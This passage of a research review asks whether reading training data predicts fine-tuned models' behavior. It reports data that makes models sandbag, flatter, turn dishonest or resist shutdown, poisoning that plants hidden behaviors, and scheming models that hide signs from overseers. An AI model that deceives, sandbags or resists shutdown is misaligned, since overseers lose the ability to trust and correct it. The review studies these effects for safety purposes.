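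Reading the data did not help predict which failures a given dataset will cause. Within a single dataset, the AUROC was 0.841 without reading and 0.842 with it. The system uses the text to estimate roughly how harmful a dataset is overall, then uses past failure rates to predict which failures are likely. Chen and colleagues call it "mostly a dataset-level hazard estimator". An observer could use it to flag a dataset as risky, but not to tell from the text whether the model would become deceptive or sycophantic.

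The size of the gain is also uncertain. The 426 test cases come from only nine datasets, six of which are versions of UltraChat. Across 200 other splits of the models and datasets between building and testing, the full system's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The system clearly beats guessing, but nine datasets are too few to show exactly how much reading the data helps.

Reading the data may not be enough to remove all of the remaining error. In the cases used to build the forecasters, differences between failures explained 8% of the variation in outcomes, differences between datasets for the same failure explained 33%, and differences between models explained 19%. The other 40% came from how particular models responded to particular datasets, and from measurement noise. The only fact the system uses about the target model is its starting rate, so it has little basis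 for predicting how that model will respond to a particular dataset.

The benchmark is easier than a developer's real task in some ways. Each question names the failure to look for, and the flawed examples make up at least 10% of every flawed dataset. By comparison, only about 250 of the 940,000 fine-tuning examples in Tülu 3 seem to have taught it to deny facts about inventors. The study also covers only supervised fine-tuning on small datasets and measures misbehavior with multiple-choice questions.

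Ordinary performance may be easier to forecast than misbehavior. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a method for predicting a fine-tuned model's performance from features of the dataset and training settings. It reports that failures are often easier to spot than successes because one serious deficiency can make a run fail.

### Using forecasts to clean the data

Chen and colleagues tested whether their system could help a classifier find training examples likely to cause problems, so that a developer could remove them. They mixed 500 harmless examples with 250 of sycophantic business advice and 250 of sandbagging on coding tasks. Without help, the classifier found only 2% of the sandbagging examples. When the researchers gave it the forecast and the reasons for it, it found 21%. Some of this gain came from rewording the classifier's instructions, since it found 9% with a more neutral prompt and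 no forecast.

The researchers then filtered 1,000 ordinary examples from UltraChat, all of which had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Their method removed 244. To check whether the choice of examples mattered, they separately deleted 244 at random. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the rate of misaligned answers, averaged over 15 failures.

| Model | No filtering | Filtering guided by forecasts | Random removal |
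|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering helped all three models, but only Qwen3.5-4B improved by more than about a quarter of a point. Random removal worked better than filtering for GPT-4.1, and the researchers have no tested explanation for this.

It is even less clear that filtering improved behavior in open conversation. The researchers used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model talks to the model under test and another scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior. They ran 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1. The average score was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data, and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. In conversations of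 up to 10 turns, the filtered version scored slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

One explanation is that UltraChat contains little that causes misalignment, so there was not much to remove. When the researchers replaced 10% of it with sycophantic advice, filtering reduced misaligned answers by 26% in one model and 59% in another. Another possibility is that a system trained to predict answers to multiple-choice questions doesn't predict behavior in long conversations very well. If so, the forecasting scores may also overstate how well it predicts the behavior users would see.

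### How well people do

Chen and colleagues tested only software, but Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) also tested people in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They studied data that looks ordinary but has an effect its readers would not expect. They mention a real case from Anthropic, which trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills and found after release that the dataset had made the model more dishonest.

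Only dozens of examples of such data are known, so the researchers built software to find more. In one method, a language model writes descriptions of possible datasets, and another model writes examples to match. The software fine-tunes a small Qwen model on each dataset and measures its behavior. It then keeps and edits the descriptions whose datasets changed the model's behavior but looked harmless to AI judges. This and three other methods produced 6,575 datasets, typically with about 150 examples each. Every dataset makes at least one of eight behaviors more common, such as threatening the user or talking as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

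For the human test, 21 machine-learning researchers each read eight datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviors each dataset would cause. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. The datasets often caused several behaviors, and naming any of them counted as correct, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

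Both figures look less impressive given that about 67% of the datasets in the test made the model more likely to resist being shut down. Someone who predicted this every time, without reading any of the data, would have done about as well as the participants. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted it often, and this prediction accounted for most of its correct guesses about behaviors other than the intended one.

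A stricter score counts only the behavior that each dataset was designed to produce. The test had eight datasets for each behavior, so always giving the same answer would score at most 12.5%. The participants scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%. The model evidently used information in the text that most participants missed. Its exact score means little, though, because Ye and colleagues chose some datasets that had been easy for GPT-5.6 models and some that had been hard.

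The full collection is better evidence of what models can learn by reading. For 20% of the datasets, none of the three versions of GPT-5.6 named the intended behavior. Three forecasters guessing independently at random would all fail about 67% of the time (⅞ × ⅞ × ⅞). Reading therefore helped considerably, even though the search had favored datasets whose intended behavior was hard for AI judges to identify.

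GPT-5.6 Sol could do this but scored no better than chance on part of Chen and colleagues' test. A difference between the tasks may explain why. Ye and colleagues told the forecaster that the data would change the model's behavior and asked it to choose how, whereas Chen and colleagues asked whether a particular change would be large enough to count. Someone reading a dataset may be able to tell in which direction it will change a model's behavior without knowing by how much.

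Ye and colleagues also found that most effects did not depend on one model. When they trained five other models from the Qwen and Llama families on each dataset, 72% of the datasets increased the intended behavior in all five. This suggests that the effects come largely from the data, which is encouraging for forecasting. But the share was only 53% for datasets that all three AI readers had got wrong, compared with 84% for those they had got right. Some effects also failed to reappear when the researchers trained the same model on the same data again. Some of the least predictable effects may therefore be partly accidents of a particular model or run, which no one could foresee by reading the data.

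### Simulating training inside the model

If an effect is invisible in the text, a forecaster might still detect it in how a model processes the text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried this on data that carries hidden preferences through subliminal learning. They ran each training example through the untrained model and recorded its internal activity at the last token. They then averaged these recordings over the dataset:

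h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

While the untrained model answered a test question, they added this average to its internal activity:

new activity = original activity + α × h

The number α sets the strength of the addition. If the altered model names pandas as its favorite animal more often than before, the method predicts that training on the data would have a similar effect. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so for Qwen3-14B it took about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

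The datasets contained ordinary-looking answers, such as lists of numbers, from a model instructed to love pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Keyword searches found nothing suspicious. GPT-4o also failed to detect the preferences, even when the researchers explained subliminal learning and told it which preference to look for. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite.

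| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method predicted only a small part of the increase. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but the model almost stopped naming the city. The four forecasts were off by about 40 percentage points on average, compared with about 46 for predicting no change.

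A general effect of fine-tuning may partly explain the failure on New York City. Training on ordinary data with no hidden preference reduced the city's share even further, to 0.8%. The hidden preference may therefore have had the predicted effect, but the much larger general effect hid it. A forecast of the finished model's answers still needed to include that larger effect.

The researchers' method of choosing α also makes the successes less convincing. They tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, explaining that they looked for the strength that brought out the preference most while the model could still write coherently. When α is 0, the forecast equals the model's original rate, so researchers who choose the α that gives the strongest preference will almost never forecast a fall. Anyone using the method on new data would also need a rule for choosing α before seeing the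 outcome, because the forecast depends heavily on α. For Reagan, with 16 training examples, the forecast was 18.4% when α was 1, 20.2% at 2 and 1.4% at 3, where the model's output had largely broken down.

The method was no better at predicting safety. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned it separately on four datasets, and the rate rose to between 41.85% and 47.85%. Their forecasts were wrong by an average of 4.0 percentage points, while predicting no change would have been wrong by 4.2. They correctly predicted that ordinary instructions on unrelated topics would raise the rate more than instructions that mentioned safety. But they predicted almost no difference between secure and insecure code, and in this experiment the secure code raised the rate slightly more.

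Wang and colleagues show that a model's internal activity contains clues that neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could find in the text. They have not yet shown that those clues lead to reliable forecasts. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders could not use it on a closed model even if the dataset were public.

### Forecasting the effect of preference data

The most accurate forecasts so far concern preference data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026), the paper behind Goodfire's findings about Dolci, used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognizable concept, such as refusing a request or discussing religion.

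The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example answers. Before training it on Dolci's preference pairs, they grouped related features and calculated a score for each group on each pair:

u = share of the group's features active in the preferred answer − share active in the rejected answer

They also sorted the pairs by topic. For each topic and each group of features, they compared the average score within the topic to the average elsewhere:

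Δ = average u within the topic − average u in all other pairs

Suppose that in pairs about dangerous requests, 30% of the refusal features are active in the average preferred answer and 50% in the average rejected one. Then u is −0.2. If u averages zero in the other pairs, Δ is also −0.2, and the forecast is that the model will refuse dangerous requests less often after training. The comparison with other pairs matters because preferred answers may be longer in general, which would make many features more active in them.

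After preference training, the researchers compared the model's new answers with its earlier ones. Their forecasts explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features had changed (R² = 0.9). A second method started from particular kinds of prompts and compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones. It explained only 58%, probably because many of the groups it found made up only about 0.1% of the data.

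Bhalla and colleagues also used these scores to make predictions that people could understand, including that the model would refuse fewer unsafe requests. Standard safety tests confirmed this, and the same weakness appeared in three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Using the prompt-based method, they predicted that the model would flatter users who proposed speculative physics theories, write more questionable fan fiction, recognize which benchmark a question came from, and add more links to answers on sensitive topics. All four behaviors increased after training, and almost all the links were made up.

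Few people would have thought to test for flattery about physics, so the method can suggest problems that nobody had named in advance. Chen and colleagues' system cannot do this, because someone must first specify which failure to look for. However, Bhalla and colleagues presented the predictions they found most interesting and did not report how many others failed, so the success rate for such predictions is unknown.

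The 90% figure is also not comparable with the scores on Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Bhalla and colleagues tested the model on prompts from the same dataset and measured the changes with the same kind of features they had used for the forecast. Many of the largest changes were in formatting and tone, which appear throughout the data, whereas Chen and colleagues mostly asked about failures in situations the training data did not cover. Bhalla and colleagues also did not compare their forecasts with those of someone who knew what preference training usually does but had never seen Dolci. That person might have predicted the same weakness, since Ai2's other preference datasets had also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

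The researchers could not always prevent problems they knew about in advance. They tried to suppress the four habits during training, and all four became less common on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically reliable. When they removed the preference pairs relevant to fan fiction, the habit still grew. They then found a much larger set of similar stories in the fine-tuning data from the previous stage. Other preference pairs had probably encouraged the model to write more fan fiction in general, including the kind it had already learned. Someone who read only the preference data would have correctly predicted the habit but wrongly expected removing those pairs to eliminate it.

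## Are models with auditable data more predictable than models with opaque data?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether models trained on data chosen to be auditable are easier to predict, whoever makes the forecast. The forecasting studies tested whether reading a dataset helps someone predict a model trained on it. Other research has compared how well models score after training on curated and uncurated text, but a higher score does not make a model more predictable.

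Auditing a corpus can change a model only through what the developer then selects, removes or rewrites. Developers who call their data auditable have selected text by different criteria, most often a clear license. None of the large models described below was trained on text chosen because people could work out what a model would learn from it.

### What researchers measured in the closest models

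Pythia is especially useful for testing the access claim, because its models were all trained on the same public text in the same known order. Researchers have used them to forecast memorization, trace toxic language and compare repeated training runs. Testing the curation claim would also require a second family of models, trained in the same way on a different kind of corpus. Olmo 3's developers measured its abilities and tried many data mixes, but no one has audited most of its public data.

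*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective dataset of about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Most documents come with a record of their source and license. The researchers trained models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters on this data and gave them three multilingual tests. The larger model scored 79.7% on grammar, almost the same as Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 (79.9%). It scored 52.6% on choosing the right ending for a story, compared with 59.4% for Gemma 3.

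Guessing would score 50% on the story test, so a forecaster could predict the Common Corpus model's average quite well but would have little chance of predicting its answer to a particular question. The scores also can't show whether a model from another training run on the same corpus would behave similarly.

Common Corpus also shows that auditable data can leave a text's licensing and original wording uncertain. It relies on OpenAlex, a catalog of scientific papers, for license information. The Common Pile, a rival corpus, excludes OpenAlex because its developers did not trust those licenses. Langlais and colleagues also replaced personal details in Common Corpus, such as phone numbers, with realistic invented ones, and used a language model to correct scanning errors. On badly damaged pages, that model may rewrite the text instead of correcting it. A reader needs the processing record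 to know which words came from the original author.

Many documents in Common Corpus are from the 19th century or earlier, and most of these have a recorded date. Researchers could train a model on only the documents dated before 1900 and confidently predict that it would know nothing about the Second World War. But this prediction depends on the cutoff date, not on how carefully anyone checked the text. Knowing the cutoff date also would not help much in predicting whether the model flatters its users.

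Synthetic text offers more control, because a developer can decide which examples to generate. The best evidence that this could make models more predictable is still the small grammar experiment by Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, in which some mixtures of artificial sentences made training runs agree. But developers can use synthetic text without letting anyone inspect it. Microsoft's Phi models are known for using synthetic text, yet *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the models with closed data.

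OPEN-1B is auditable in another sense, because outsiders can check its training steps as well as its data. Its developers released the pretraining data and a checkpoint for every 100 training steps (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). They also fixed the order in which chips add numbers, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same weights. No single computer could repeat the whole run in a reasonable time, but many people could check different steps.

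OPEN-1B's pretraining can be repeated exactly, so people can confirm that the developer used no data beyond the published corpus. Zingg and colleagues point out that users of other open models can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data, since retraining is expensive and would produce slightly different weights anyway. A forecaster could read such a model's entire published corpus without knowing that the developer had also trained on something else. But repeating one run exactly doesn't help a forecaster predict how a run with a different random seed would turn out, or how the finished model will answer a new question.

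### What a matched comparison looks like

The Common Pile is an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*) checked its licenses unusually carefully. For web pages, they searched for signs of an open license, then manually checked the 1,000 sites with the most text. They also left out text generated by language models, because its legal status is unclear when the model learned from unlicensed data.

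To test the quality of the data, the researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on seven corpora. All the models had the same design, tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and training budget of 28 billion tokens. One corpus was a filtered version of the Common Pile, three were other openly licensed collections, and three contained unlicensed text. Because the models differed only in their data, the researchers could attribute most of the differences in scores to the corpora.

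The Common Pile model beat the models trained on the other openly licensed collections on every test. FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, produced the best model on most tests. The Common Pile model did best on two tests of academic knowledge. On three tests of common sense, it did significantly worse than all three models trained on unlicensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues suggest that this is because the Common Pile has many scholarly documents and too little text such as personal blogs and hobby sites. Someone who had seen only the list of sources might have predicted this pattern, but the researchers proposed the explanation after they had the scores.

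With a few additions, the same design could test predictability. Researchers would train several models on each corpus, ask people to predict the models' behavior beforehand, and compare the forecast errors.

*From Zero to Hero* (2026), a paper on Armenian language models, includes a small forecast of this kind. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, with two or three seeds each. The curve they fitted to the models' prediction errors also matched a separate model with 1.3 billion parameters. This was a short extrapolation, and it concerned how well the models predict text, not how they behave. The models also all used the same data recipe. Fitting separate curves for curated and crawled text could have shown which kind of data allowed more accurate forecasts.

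The closest comparison of calibration is in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026). Li fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to read reports of medical trials and judge whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not significantly changed an outcome. Li trained one version on all 2,657 available articles and another on the 1,431 whose licenses clearly allowed reuse. With the same training settings, the second version was less accurate.

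A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. The average gap between stated probability and accuracy was 1.2 percentage points for the final model trained on all the articles and 1.7 for the one trained on licensed articles. Even a perfectly calibrated model could show a gap of up to about 1.8 points by chance on a test of that size, so these results give no reason to think licensing affected calibration.

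They also can't settle the curation claim, because the licensed version had only about half as many training examples and both versions began with a model whose pretraining data is closed. But Li's experiment does show that users can predict some errors without seeing any training data. Accepting only the 80% of answers in which the licensed version was most confident reduced the error rate from 7.3% to 2.6%.

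### Why comparing existing models would mislead

Comparing existing models with auditable data to those with opaque data would not isolate the effect of auditability, because the models differ in many other ways, including capability. *Instella* (2025) reports that earlier fully open models with 3 billion parameters scored considerably lower than the best open-weight models on difficult tests. The largest Common Pile models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, while Qwen3 8B, which is similar in size, was trained on 36 trillion.

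A weak model may be predictable because it fails every time, or unpredictable because it guesses. Stronger models can also misbehave in ways that weaker ones rarely do, as with emergent misalignment. Someone who compared a small open model with GPT-4.1 might therefore mistake an effect of capability for an effect of open data.

Also, the models trained on Common Corpus and the Common Pile are mainly pretrained models that continue text, whereas ChatGPT and Claude have had extensive post-training. Post-training may make a model more consistent in ordinary conversations, but it may also introduce habits that nobody intended.

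Closed products also change in ways unrelated to their training data. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that companies update their products, add hidden instructions and filter answers, often without telling users. They cite a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which scores on recognizing prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between versions released three months apart. A forecaster might do better with an open model simply because it stays the same, and downloadable weights are enough to ensure that even if the training data remains secret.

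Researchers have also studied models such as Pythia much more closely than most others. This could make Pythia look less predictable, because people have found more of its oddities, or more predictable, because forecasters can look them up. The comparison of Tülu 3 with closed models had a similar problem, because the search for failures used Tülu 3's training prompts.

Choosing data that can be published can also affect which text developers use and how often they repeat it. Zingg and colleagues note that developers who plan to release their data may avoid useful text that could expose them to lawsuits. Openly licensed text is also scarce. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues had to train on some sources up to 16 times, and repetition encourages memorization. If their model behaved unusually, the cause could be the repetition rather than the text's auditability.

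Even the models with the most open data learned from text that people have mostly not read. The manual checks on the Common Pile verified licenses by website and video channel, not for every document, and text with a clear license can still teach a model unwanted behavior.

### What openness can achieve

Biderman and colleagues set a higher standard than open data. They argue that a science of AI should let people do three things, each harder than the last: predict a model's properties from its training, intervene when training goes wrong, and design training that reliably produces the properties they want. The curation claim is mostly about design, since it assumes developers can choose data that leads to regular behavior.

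In one of their examples, a developer wants women's share of an image generator's pictures of each profession to match their share of that profession in the United States. Matching those shares in the training images is not enough, and no current training method achieves the goal. The developer could audit every training image and know the exact proportions, but still not know what proportions the model would produce.

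Biderman and colleagues argue that trial and error isn't enough, even if models keep improving, because without a theory developers can't anticipate failures or know whether a fix will work on the next model. They also reject the view that neural networks are too complex or random for theory, because thermodynamics and genetics also involve chance but still make successful statistical predictions. This second argument is persuasive for average behavior, but it gives less reason to expect that we can predict exactly what one model will do.

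A third view is that AI systems can discover how to build better models even if people don't understand the discoveries. Biderman and colleagues object that this would replace one black box with another. That is a good objection if the goal is understanding, but if the goal is only prediction, an AI forecaster that nobody understands would still be valuable if its forecasts were accurate. The last view is that urgent safety problems require quick fixes after training. Biderman and colleagues accept that such fixes are often necessary, but argue that the fixes don't remove the causes of failures.

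Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about open data in *Project Greenhouse*. They build search models from scratch and want every dataset and processing step behind them to be public. They argue that without the pretraining corpus, researchers often can't tell whether a model memorized a fact or inferred it from other facts. They acknowledge that transparency alone is not enough to understand a model, and that researchers also need to change the data and see what happens.

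For many behaviors, an organization can't count on fixing a model by removing the training data it objects to and training again. When Rosser and Lee removed the examples that seemed most responsible for several of a model's habits, the habits usually remained. Lin and colleagues call removal and retraining "straightforward", which is reasonable when the problem is that the developer had no right to use the text, because removing the text solves that problem whatever the model does.

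Zingg and colleagues doubt that open training data makes a model much more trustworthy. People can read software and usually tell what it will do, but they can't read a huge corpus and tell how a model trained on it will behave. An attacker may need only a few documents to plant a hidden behavior, and can disguise them. Open data may also help attackers. For example, they could look for languages that are rare in the safety training data, in which the model is more likely to comply with harmful requests. This attack relies on a form of the access claim, because attackers would use the data to predict where a model will fail.

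Forecasters may only need private access to the data. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outside experts examine how developers train their most advanced models. The experts could test checkpoints, inspect training data, and review how developers responded to warning signs. Apollo mainly wants to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model might show signs of scheming during training but hide them by the end.

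To protect trade secrets, the experts could work on the developer's computers, with strict limits on how much data they can take away. They could also send the developer instructions for an AI model to search the data, and receive only the results. Apollo warns that inspecting the data without reviewing the developer's decisions could create false confidence. A developer that adds examples of acceptable reasoning whenever it sees something worrying may teach the model to hide the problem, even though each dataset looks harmless. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. It admits that nobody yet knows how best to do them.

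Governments could go further and require developers to publish nearly all their research, while keeping model weights and much of the training data in secure data centers. Many more experts could then check developers' safety arguments. But rivals would learn how to build similar models, and forecasters would still lack some of the data.

### An experiment that could settle the question

An experiment could test the access and curation claims together. Researchers could start with the seven corpora that Kandpal, Lester and colleagues compared, and train five models on each, using different random seeds. All 35 models would have the same size, design, training budget and post-training. Each corpus would supply the same amount of distinct text, so that no model repeated its data more than the others.

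The four openly licensed corpora differ from the others in subject matter as well as licensing. To separate these effects, the researchers could also build two new corpora from matched pairs of documents. One corpus would contain documents that auditors had read and approved, and the other would contain unread web pages matched to them by subject and approximate length. The auditors would check for misleading patterns, unclear origins and licensing problems.

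Before anyone tested the models, the researchers would randomly assign forecasters to three groups. One group could search and read the whole corpus, another would get only a datasheet, and the third would learn nothing about the data. All three groups would know the models' size and training method and how often similar models had shown each behavior. These rates matter because Chen and colleagues found that past failure rates were more useful than reading the data. The forecasters would not know the names of the corpora, so they could not look up published results.

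They would all have the same time to estimate the probability of behaviors such as giving in when a user wrongly objects, refusing a harmless request, or answering a particular question correctly. The researchers would publish the questions and scoring rules in advance and register the forecasts before testing the models.

Repeated training runs would show how much of the error came from chance. If a behavior appears in a share p of runs and the forecast is q, then

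expected Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Suppose a behavior appears in 80% of runs and the forecast is 60%. The expected Brier score is 0.20, of which 0.04 comes from the error in the forecast and 0.16 from differences between runs. Curated data could lower the score by making the behavior's frequency easier to estimate, or by making runs agree more often, which would move that frequency closer to 0% or 100%.

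The researchers would also have to allow for how common each behavior is. Suppose a failure appears in 10% of the tests of curated models and 40% of the tests of web models. Always forecasting those rates would give Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.24. If forecasters scored 0.08 and 0.18, the curated models would look much more predictable. But the forecasters would have reduced the error by only 11% for the curated models, compared with 25% for the web models. The researchers should report both the raw scores and these reductions, and check whether any advantage remains on questions where the two kinds of model are about equally likely to succeed.

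| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Forecasters with the full corpus beat those who know nothing about the data | The access claim |
| Forecasters with a datasheet do as well as those with the full corpus | The access claim, but a good description is enough |
| Forecasters who know nothing about the data predict the audited models better than the matched web models | The curation claim |
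| Training runs on audited data agree more often | The curation claim, because the models are steadier for everyone |
| Full access helps only with the audited models | A combination of the two claims: auditing makes the data more useful to read |
| Licensed corpora do better, but the audited corpus does no better than its matched web corpus | Neither claim: the advantage probably comes from subject matter or another difference between the corpora |

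Finding no difference would count against the claims only if the experiment were large enough to detect one. In Chen and colleagues' study, reading the data improved the Brier score by 0.015. If the difference between two groups' squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, an experiment would need about 900 independent questions to measure the average difference with a standard error of 0.005. It would need more if the questions were similar, because a model's answers to similar questions tend to be right or wrong together.

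At Tice and colleagues' estimate of $35,000 per 6.9-billion-parameter model, 35 models would cost about $1.2 million, and ten more for the matched corpora would add $350,000. A trial with 1.7-billion-parameter models would be much cheaper and could show whether the method works, but models that small might not show the behaviors that most worry developers. The researchers should also test every model before and after post-training, because turning a model into an assistant could erase or reverse an advantage from curated pretraining data.
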